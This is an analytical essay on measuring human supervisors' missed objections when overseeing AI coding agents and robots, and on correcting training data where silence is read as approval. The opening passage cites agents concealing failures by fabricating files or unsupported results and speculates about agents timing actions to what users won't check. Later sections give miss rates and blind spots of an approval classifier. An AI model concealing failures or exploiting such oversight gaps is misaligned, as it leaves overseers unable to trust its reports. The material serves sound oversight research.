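They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which faults its user is unlikely to inspect and time its actions or word its explanations accordingly. Research they cite has found agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. But an agent can conceal a failure without predicting what a particular user will check, so this possibility is more speculative than the loop itself.

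Jackson and colleagues' point about demanding users suggests that the loop might not run unchecked. If an agent's code crashes, the user will complain even if the agent's summary was reassuring. Such complaints would limit the loop where faults quickly cause visible trouble, but much less where the harm appears months later or falls on someone else.

Another objection is that users can give low ratings to outputs that make checking harder. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so their ratings may reward the very outputs that make checking harder. They think companies can rely on approvals only if they audit them against independent measures of how well people check.

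## How can missed objections be measured?

Measuring how many faults a supervisor missed requires information beyond the log of her interventions, because the same log fits many combinations of fault rate and detection rate. An engineer can plant faults and count how many she stops, have someone re-examine a random sample of the episodes she let pass, or have two people look for faults separately and compare what they find.

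### Planting faults on purpose

When an experimenter plants the faults, the detection rate is the number caught divided by the number planted. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt.

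The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI system that reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

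Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to fatigue, but people who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may be over-represented among those who reached 50. If the testers raised no false alarms, an approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 prompts.

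A different group of testers would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a proportion p from n independent tests is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.136 and n = 1,053, this gives 0.136 ± 0.021, or roughly 11.5 to 15.7 percent.

The formula works here because each tester saw only one planted command. Suppose Anthropic had instead tested 105 people ten times each. Someone who approves one dangerous command without reading it will probably approve the next, so ten results from one person carry less information than ten results from ten people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the width of the interval by

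√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.3, the interval becomes nearly twice as wide, running from about 9.6 to 17.6 percent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single errors when it calculated its intervals.

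Small tests can look more conclusive than they are. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found all 12 defects planted in short programs. But the confidence interval for its detection rate is 75.8 to 100 percent, so it might miss nearly a quarter of such defects.

A confidence interval also doesn't account for differences between the test and real work. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the average detection rate of almost every system rose as the planted errors became more blatant.

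The classifier's measured miss rate varied widely with the faults used to test it. It missed 11 percent of the commands planted for the testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Because the second sample was so small, its confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. That sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, so it left out any that escaped both. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier didn't monitor some file edits.

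A detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would stop every dangerous command. In the earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the comparison in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, where it also promoted auto mode as a way to get more work done. The company commissioned the study and is the only source for its results, although the outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too wide for a modest bias to explain. The result is weaker evidence about a careful developer working on an important system, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In a blog post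 with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts tire people out but points out that the classifier would have let 11 percent of the harmful actions through.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and later put the figure at 97 percent. Very different users could produce the second number:

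| | Requests that are faults | Faults refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user, good agent | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Inattentive user, poor agent | 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| User who refuses at random | any share | 3% | 3% | 97% |

The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as ambiguous. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the prompts may have covered different actions. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many people click by reflex. The planted commands are much better evidence of this than the approval rate. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't show how many faults they catch.

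The ambiguity remains even when researchers follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

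Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval best explains this pattern. They reason that people with good grounds for trusting the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality.

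### Auditing episodes that passed in silence

Planted faults show how a supervisor handles the faults that an engineer thought of. An audit can find the ones the learner actually commits. Suppose the dishwasher robot has completed 10,000 episodes without an intervention, each consisting of loading one item. An engineer picks 400 at random, and an auditor watches the recordings slowly and inspects the dishes. The auditor finds 20 faults, which is 5 percent, so the 10,000 silent episodes probably contain about 500. If the supervisor also intervened correctly in 100 other episodes, then

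detection rate = 100 / (100 + 500) ≈ 17%

The 95 percent interval for the share of silent episodes with faults is about 2.9 to 7.1 percent, which means 290 to 710 missed faults and a detection rate of 12 to 26 percent.

An audit can also show whether the supervisor misses some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose 18 of the 20 faults were scratches and two were spills, while 90 of her 100 interventions were over spills and ten were over scratches. The silent episodes would then contain about 450 scratches and 50 spills, so she would have caught about 64 percent of the spills but only 2 percent of the scratches. The overall figure of 17 percent doesn't show this difference. The estimate for spills is very rough because it is based on only two spills found in the audit.

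The auditor can make mistakes too. An auditor who notices only 80 percent of faults will find 20 when the sample contains 25, and the supervisor's true detection rate is then about 14 percent. An auditor who wrongly objects to 1 percent of good episodes will add about four false faults to the sample. Removing them would lower the estimate of missed faults to 400 and raise the estimated detection rate to 20 percent. False objections matter more as real faults become rarer, because they make up a larger share of what the auditor reports.

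The audit should be blind so that the auditor's expectations don't affect the result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that, in studies of whether AI saves time, an independent auditor check the finished work without knowing whether the worker used AI. Similarly, a robot's auditor shouldn't know whether the supervisor intervened. The engineer can hide this by mixing in recordings of interventions, cut just before the supervisor takes over. The auditor's judgments of these recordings also show how many of the interventions were false alarms.

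Even an audit that finds nothing leaves room for missed faults. After k clean audits, the highest fault rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

For 400 clean audits this is about 0.75 percent, so the 10,000 silent episodes could still contain 75 faults. For an example where checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85 percent, Lijo calculates that it would take 352 audited drafts, all clean, to justify stopping.

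The engineer can scale up the result from 400 episodes to 10,000 only if the 400 are picked at random. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves a long run of submissions. This could catch careless reviewers, but the fault rate in those runs wouldn't apply to other submissions. Anthropic's review of real Claude Code sessions has a similar limit. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These figures don't give the rate of harm across all sessions, and they leave out any harm the system failed to flag.

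### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who search the same episodes independently can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 40 percent. If the 20 faults on the second list are 40 percent of the total, there are 50 in all:

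total ≈ (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together the reviewers found 38 different faults, so both missed about 12 others. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the total number of faults could plausibly be from 38 to a little over 60.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the episodes also contain 50 scratches that neither reviewer can see, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 100. Faults that are merely harder to see cause a smaller error in the same direction, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. The estimate is also too low if the reviewers talk to each other, and too high if they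 divide the work, because their lists then overlap too little.

Anthropic's figures allow a check of this method, because the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. Treating the testers as one reviewer and the classifier as the other gives

(143 × 937) / 137 ≈ 978

The estimated total is only 7 percent too low. But the testers and the classifier together caught 943 commands, so the method implies that 35 escaped both, when 110 did. Although the testers were people and the classifier is an AI system, they tended to miss the same commands. The classifier caught 96 percent of the commands that testers caught but only 88 percent of the rest.

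*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. The two-reviewer estimate is therefore better used as a minimum number of faults than as a measure of how many remain.

### Gaze, time and confidence

Recording where a supervisor looks or how long she takes costs companies much less than running audits. These signals are better evidence that she didn't check an action than that she did. If she approves a 40-word command after half a second, she can't have read it. If she takes a minute, she may have been reading it carefully or answering an email.

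Long delays can be especially misleading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the code probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. Confidence is also a weak guide, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were nearly as confident about code with hidden defects as about code they had fixed.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention, but people can look straight at a fault without recognising it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for a rare letter among similar ones. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed the letter 32 percent of the time. In 17.8 percent of cases they missed it without ever looking at it, and in about another 14 percent they looked at it and still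 missed it. A system that counted every glance as a check would have wrongly recorded the letter as checked in more than two-fifths of the misses.

Such signals become more useful once tests with planted faults have shown how they relate to detection. The number of earlier prompts doesn't measure attention by itself, but Anthropic's test linked a higher number to a fall in detection from 17 to 5 percent. This link may not hold for other people or tasks.

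### Do planted faults change the supervisor?

Airport security has long tested screeners with planted faults. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate from the Government Accountability Office, describes a system called threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A screener who identifies too few of them in a month must take remedial training. The system is also meant to keep screeners attentive, because real weapons are rare.

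People miss rare targets more often than common ones. Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found very poor detection of the rarest items across millions of searches in a smartphone game. Planting faults makes targets more common, so it might raise the detection rate it is meant to measure.

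In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays with planted targets and gave feedback after each one, students found more of the real targets without more false alarms. The improvement may also last after the extra targets are removed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which screeners did better on a set of bags with many threats and kept some of that advantage when threats became rare again.

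This makes it hard to measure one supervisor's detection rate. If the rate is about 15 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes around 49 planted faults. Adding those to 1,000 actions that contain 10 real faults would raise the fault rate from 1 percent to 5.6 percent, and the supervisor might well become more alert. Anthropic avoided this by planting a single command per person, but its result applies to the group and doesn't show which testers were careful.

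A company could plant faults permanently, so that the miss rate it measures is also its supervisors' normal miss rate. The planted faults would need to resemble the real ones. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a similar experiment suggested that participants looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter. A dishwasher supervisor who sees many planted spills might therefore get an excellent score but miss as many scratches as before.

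Planted faults can also make people more willing to object without making them better at telling good from bad. Chen and Howe had volunteers look for blurred ovals that resembled tumours. In one condition, they planted enough extra targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Compared with having two people read each image, adding targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, while the volunteers' ability to tell targets from other images stayed about the same. Becker and colleagues found no such rise in false alarms, perhaps because their target, a T, is easy to recognise once someone has looked at it. Faults in code or in a robot's movements are often harder to recognise, like the blurred ovals.

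AI supervisors, too, respond to how common they expect faults to be. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs against company filings. When he told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none.

Unrealistic faults cause a different error, because people may recognise them as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the projected threats. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For images of loose items in a tray, the figure was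 65 percent. If the threats in these images were easier to spot, 88 percent overstates how well the screeners would detect real weapons.

Other kinds of test can produce far higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The gap can't be attributed to unrealistic images alone, because the people and procedures also differed.

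Secrecy matters as much as realism. US airports also run undercover tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. In 2015 the agency in charge hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Grover reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of these airports, and that officials already suspected problems keeping the local tests secret. If reviewers at a software company warn each other about planted faults, the company's tests could likewise overstate how many faults they usually catch.

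If the supervisor misses a planted fault, the engineers have to keep it out of the training data, whatever the design. Otherwise the learner will treat the fault as behaviour she approved.

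## How can training data be corrected for missed objections?

An engineer who knows how often the supervisor catches each kind of fault can correct the log by division. If there are no false alarms,

fault rate = intervention rate / detection rate

The dishwasher's supervisor noticed 90 percent of spills and 10 percent of scratches. Her intervention rates were 9 percent for spills and 3 percent for scratches. Dividing each intervention rate by the share she noticed gives the true rates, 10 percent for spills and 30 percent for scratches.

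The same correction works during training. RLIF gives a penalty of −1 for each intervention. Dividing that by the detection rate makes the penalty about −1.1 for a spill and −10 for a scratch, so each scratch the supervisor catches also counts for the nine she misses. Per 100 runs, the penalties total −40 for the present grip and −65 for the tighter grip, so the learner keeps the present grip.

The engineer has to correct the count for each kind of fault separately. Dividing all interventions by the overall detection rate of 30 percent would give 40 faults for the present grip and 35 for the tighter one, so the learner would still choose the wrong grip. The correction therefore requires a record of what each intervention was about, which a press of a stop button doesn't provide. If the supervisor never notices a kind of fault, there are no interventions to scale up.

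If she also objects to good behaviour at a rate u, the formula becomes

fault rate = (intervention rate − u) / (detection rate − u)

Even rare false alarms matter when the supervisor catches few problems. If she wrongly objected to 1 percent of the runs without a scratch, an intervention rate of 3 percent would imply scratches in 22 percent of runs instead of 30 percent.

### Errors in the detection rate

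Suppose the engineer believes that the supervisor catches 20 percent of scratches when she really catches 10. The estimate is then 15 percent, half the true rate. Guessing too low does more damage, since an assumed detection rate of 5 percent gives an estimate of 60 percent. Bekker and colleagues derive a general formula for this bias, in which the error is proportional to

1 − (true detection rate / assumed detection rate)

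This is 0.5 in the first case, so the estimate misses half the real faults. It is −1 in the second case, so the estimate adds one nonexistent fault for every real one.

Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If an engineer plants 50 scratches and the supervisor catches five, the supervisor's detection rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percent. The estimated scratch rate then ranges from 14 to 69 percent.

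A rough correction can be enough to make a decision. Per 100 runs, the tighter grip prevents five spills but leads to three more interventions over scratches. After correction, the present grip looks better if the engineer estimates the detection rate for scratches at below 60 percent.

A low detection rate also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. The supervisor notices 10 percent of scratches, so each intervention counts for ten. In 1,000 runs she would intervene over about 30 scratches, but if she happened to catch 36, the estimated scratch rate would rise from 30 to 36 percent. The 95 percent interval extends about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate for scratches, compared with 2 for spills. If she noticed every scratch, it would extend about 3 points, and matching that precision at 10 percent detection would take about 14 times as many runs.

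Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, studied the same problem in systems that recommend films or products. A user who doesn't click on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. They propose "clipping", which limits how much weight any one click can get. Limiting each scratch to a weight of five would halve the width of the interval, but it would also cut the estimate to 15 percent, the same result as if the engineer had mistaken the detection rate for 20 percent. Clipping can be worthwhile in a short log, but in a long one the noise would average out anyway and the bias from clipping would remain.

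### Treating silence as unlabelled data

Division corrects the totals, but a learner also has to decide what to do with each silent action. Positive-unlabelled learning treats these actions as unlabelled instead of approved. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to do this with an ordinary classifier. In the terms used here, the engineer first trains a model g(x) to predict, from a description x of an action and its situation, whether the supervisor intervened. If c is her detection rate, then

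P(fault | x) = g(x) / c

This assumes no false alarms and uniform misses, so that c is the same for every fault. Suppose c is 15 percent and the model predicts an intervention on some action 3 percent of the time. The action is then a fault 20 percent of the time. When the supervisor stays silent, the probability that it was a fault is

w(x) = [(1 − c) / c] × [g(x) / (1 − g(x))]

which here is about 0.175. The training data then include the silent action twice, as a fault with weight 0.175 and as acceptable behaviour with weight 0.825.

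Elkan and Noto also estimate c from the log itself, by averaging g(x) over the actions that drew an intervention. In a demonstration with artificial data, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. A log alone can't distinguish rare faults from missed ones, so the method depends on an added assumption, that any action resembling a corrected one is certainly a fault.

In the scratch example, this assumption fails if every run looks the same to the robot's camera, whether or not it scratches a plate. The model then predicts a 3 percent chance of an intervention over scratches for every run, so its average prediction over the corrected runs is also 3 percent. The method uses that average as the detection rate and divides 3 percent by 0.03, which gives an estimate that 100 percent of runs leave a scratch.

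Bekker and colleagues allow for some faults being missed more often than others. Their method counts every action the supervisor doesn't object to as acceptable, then corrects for the faults she missed. If her detection rate for a particular fault is e, each one she catches counts as 1/e faults and 1 − 1/e acceptable actions. The second number is negative, which offsets the missed faults that were counted as acceptable. For example, if she catches 3 of the 30 scratches in 100 runs, e is 0.1, and those 3 count as 30 faults and −27 acceptable runs. Adding the 97 runs she didn't object to gives 70 acceptable runs, which is the correct total.

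When nobody has measured e, a learner can sometimes estimate it if detection depends on fewer factors than the faults do. For example, the supervisor's chance of noticing a scratch might depend only on whether the plate is at the front or the back of the machine, while the chance of a scratch also depends on the grip and the type of plate. The chance of missing a scratch is then the same throughout each location, so the engineer can treat front and back as two separate problems. Each problem still needs another assumption, such as that some actions are unmistakably faults. Bekker and colleagues also give a method that alternates between estimating which actions are faults and estimating how likely the supervisor is to catch them.

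These corrections don't help if the supervisor's attention depends on something missing from the data, such as a clink that made her look up. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that modelling is impossible in that case until someone records the missing variable.

### Weighting silence by attention

The detection rate is the chance that the supervisor was watching multiplied by the chance that, if she was watching, she noticed the fault and acted. A supervisor who watches 80 percent of the time, and notices and acts on one scratch in eight while watching, has a detection rate of 10 percent. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical parallel. If doctors store only positive test results, a disease appears in a patient's record only if a doctor tested for it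 and stored the result.

Engineers may know more about her watching than about her noticing, for instance from a camera that tracks her gaze. They can then give each silent action the weight

weight = P(she was watching | she stayed silent)

and give each intervention a weight of 1. If she was certainly on the phone, her silence gets no weight. *Parenting* (2019) describes a training method that does this automatically, because a person judges recordings of the learner and actions that nobody views have no effect. In a small simulated world, the learner could take a forbidden shortcut without punishment whenever its supervisor was absent. After training with the supervisor present, it still behaved correctly in 96 of 100 trials without her, and in the other four it walked into a wall.

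Attention weights are accurate only if she intervenes on every fault that occurs while she is watching. They remove the false approvals recorded while she was on the phone, but the hidden scratches still count as approved because she was looking at the robot when it made them.

Even when the assumption holds, the weights can distort a choice that affects several parts of a task. Suppose the supervisor watches 80 percent of the actions at the front of the dishwasher and 10 percent of those at the back, and the robot places as many plates in one as in the other. It can choose between two grips:

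| | Firm grip | Soft grip |
|---|---|---|
| Faults at the front | 10% | 15% |
| Faults at the back | 30% | 10% |
| True average | 20% | 12.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 12.2% | 14.4% |

The learner picks the firm grip because the front carries eight times as much weight as the back. Saito and colleagues prove that an established recommendation method has this bias, which makes it inaccurate for items that people seldom see. They correct this by giving more weight to clicks on those items. This is the same correction as dividing by the detection rate, and it has the same sensitivity to chance.

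They also find that the simpler practice of giving every click the same extra weight removes the bias only if users see everything. By the same reasoning, the extra weight that IWR and Liu et al. give to interventions doesn't correct for missed faults.

### Learning what a trainer's silence means

A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and never scolds expresses disapproval by withholding a treat. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learner that infers what each trainer's silence means in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) describe it more fully in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

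Volunteers, many of whom had trained real dogs, taught a cartoon dog to chase rats by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In 125 of 227 sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they mainly punished, and in three they seldom did either. Silence therefore most often meant disapproval. Paid online workers, however, usually responded to both kinds of move in 151 of 178 sessions with the cartoon dog. A supervisor who can only take over from a robot has no way to reward it, so she is limited to mainly punishing, which very few trainers did when they could also reward.

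In Loftin and colleagues' model, a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was correct, and with probability μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. This gives

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a trainer who mostly rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows 14 percent of correct actions and 86 percent of wrong ones. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two percentages swap.

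The learner, called I-SABL, doesn't know at the start how often the trainer stays silent after right actions (μ₊) and wrong ones (μ₋). It soon learns the right action in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments. It estimates both rates from her feedback in those situations, then uses them to interpret her silence elsewhere. In a study that 26 people completed, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that ignored silence.

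Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test what happens when a learner makes the wrong assumption. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the intended behaviour in a grid of squares with goals and obstacles.

| How the learner treats silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Infers its meaning | 69 | 76 |
| Knows its meaning from the start | 65 | 51 |
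| Ignores it | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite meaning | Usually never learned | Usually never learned |

Learners that ignored silence learned two to four times slower than learners that knew what it meant, but those that misread it usually failed to learn the task. An engineer who is unsure what a supervisor's silence means therefore has good reason to discard it, as HG-DAgger does.

I-SABL assumes that a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after any wrong action, which is a weakness when supervisors are distracted. Suppose a movement always scratches the underside of a plate, and the supervisor objects once in ten times. A learner that used the settings for a trainer who mostly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) would treat the nine silences as strong approval and the one objection as a mistake. Starting from even odds, it would conclude that the movement was correct by about 650,000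 to 1. If μ₋ were instead set to 0.9 for scratches, the nine silences would not change the odds, and the one objection would make them 19 to 1 that the movement was a fault.

The model also assumes that trainers keep the same habits. In the first study, people changed theirs partway through about 15 percent of sessions, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also found that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. Loftin and colleagues could estimate how often trainers made mistakes only from the rewards and punishments they gave, so they couldn't tell whether a silent trainer had misjudged the action.

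### Predicting when a person will intervene

MILE, a method developed by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models a supervisor's decision to intervene with the formula Φ(G − c), where G is how much better her own action would be than the one she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. She is likely to step in when G is greater than c. Because her own choice and her expectation are both unknown, MILE trains one neural network to represent each. The first is the robot's policy, which stands in for her own choices, and the second is her mental model of the robot. Training adjusts both until the formula predicts the interventions and silences in the log, while the policy also learns to copy her corrections.

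Silence affects the policy only through this prediction. If the formula predicts a takeover and none happens, training reduces the gap between what the policy would do and what the supervisor seems to have expected. If the formula already predicts silence, training changes the policy little. Unlike IWR and Sirius, this method doesn't train the robot to copy its own uncorrected actions.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the formula on ten people aged 20 to 28, who supervised a robot arm trying to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. Each participant first watched three attempts to see what the robot could do. After that, they could take over at any time, and did so about 30 to 40 percent of the time. MILE predicted these interventions better than two alternatives. One always predicted that the person would not intervene, which would be right 60 to 70 percent of the time. The other was a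 neural network that had learned from earlier rounds to predict interventions without any theory of why they happen.

In a separate test with a human supervisor, a robot trained with MILE succeeded at the same task 80 percent of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods based on imitation struggled to improve. MILE also did best or tied for best in simulations, but the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so those tests favoured it.

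The user study is good evidence that MILE can predict when attentive people take over in a short session. It doesn't show that MILE's explanation for their silence is correct, because nobody counted the faults that participants missed. A model could predict perfectly that a supervisor will stay silent about scratches and still be wrong about why. MILE has no way to represent a scratch she didn't see, so her silence can only count as evidence that her own action would have been little better. To test the explanation, researchers would have to plant faults and check whether the model can distinguish the ones she missed from the ones she didn't mind.

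A natural extension, which Korkmaz and Bıyık don't test, is to multiply the formula by the probability *a* that she is watching:

P(intervene) = a × Φ(G − c)

If c is 1 and she always watches, she is 37 times as likely to stay silent after an action that is as good as her own (G = 0) as after a bad one (G = 3). If she watches 30 percent of the time, she is only 1.3 times as likely. The log can help distinguish inattention from a high cost of intervening, because a high cost mostly suppresses objections to small faults, while inattention suppresses objections to serious ones too. But this works only if the learner already has a good idea of which faults are serious.

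Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that MILE assumes people can predict the robot accurately, and that its formula uses only the current situation. But people may wait to see whether a robot recovers, and the supervisors in the *Q-OIL* study reacted mainly to a lack of recent progress.

### Discounting uncritical approval

Hospitals face a similar problem when software recommends treatments and clinicians accept or override them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a way to train such software on clinicians' decisions that takes account of their competence. In their main example, the software recommends that three clinicians start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of being hospitalised:

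- Clinician A, an experienced doctor, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts.
- Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, agrees that the drug is recommended but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist.
- Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts without much thought, as she does with 95 percent of recommendations.

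Simple counting gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only A's decision is reliable evidence about the recommendation. Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a competence score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and model acceptance as

P(accept) = σ(β × [R(recommended) − R(default)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the value of a treatment, the default is what the clinician would otherwise do, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. A larger β means the clinician's choices follow the true values more closely, so the software learns more from those choices.

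With invented values of β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, if κ is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for C, then β is 2.3 for A and 0.9 for C. If the drug is either better than the default by 1 or worse by 1, A's acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the drug by about 10, and C's by about 2.5.

C's acceptance still counts for too much. If she accepts 95 percent of good recommendations and 95 percent of bad ones, her acceptance shouldn't change the odds that a recommendation is good. Reducing her β to zero would achieve that, but the model would then predict that she accepts half of all recommendations at random. Adding a separate term for each clinician's tendency to accept would let the model match her actual acceptance rate without treating her acceptance as evidence.

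The framework's method of estimating each clinician's competence, κ, may make the problem worse. It holds the current values R fixed, measures how well they predict each clinician's decisions, and gives a higher κ to clinicians whose decisions fit. It then updates R, giving these clinicians more weight, and repeats. Because the software recommends whatever R currently ranks highest, a clinician who accepts 95 percent of its recommendations fits R better than an expert who rejects 15 percent for good reasons, and could end up with a higher κ.

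Singh and colleagues recognise much of this danger. They write that patients' outcomes could eventually expose a clinician like C, but that until enough outcomes accumulate, her acceptances count as much as informed ones and bias early training toward whatever the system already recommends. They suggest giving all decisions little weight at first and looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. They would also reject a trained model if the treatments it prefers are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires careful causal analysis, since clinicians may have overridden the software because a patient was unusually ill.

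The size of the weights can also decide the result. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 clinicians, of whom 35 override a correct recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out. Using the invented values above as voting weights, with κ at 0.2 for those 35 and 0.9 for the other 15, the recommendation wins 34.5 to 31.5. If β₁ is 1 instead of 2, it loses 21 to 24.5. The software might then stop making the recommendation, and clinicians could no longer show that it was right.

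The paper reports no test of whether the framework works. It says that validation is under way and that the ideas came from work in a live deployment. Its authors work at Altitude, a company in this field, and the paper argues that companies that start collecting such data early gain a growing advantage. The framework usefully describes why acceptances differ in value, but the paper offers no evidence that software can measure the difference.

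### What each method needs to know

All of these corrections replace the assumption that silence means approval with some other assumption about the supervisor.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Result if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the detection rate | A measured rate for each kind of fault | The rate still holds, and the false-alarm rate is known | Estimates are too high or too low, often by a large factor |
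| Positive-unlabelled learning (Elkan and Noto) | Only the log | Misses are uniform, and corrected actions are unmistakable faults | Hard-to-see faults look rare, or all faults look too common |
| Weighting by attention | A record of when she was watching | She catches every fault she watches | Faults she can't see still count as approved |
| I-SABL (Loftin and colleagues) | Some explicit feedback from each trainer | Habits are stable and the same for every kind of fault | Repeated silence can outweigh a correct objection |
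| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Interventions and silences | She is watching and predicts the robot accurately | Missed faults look like faults she didn't mind |
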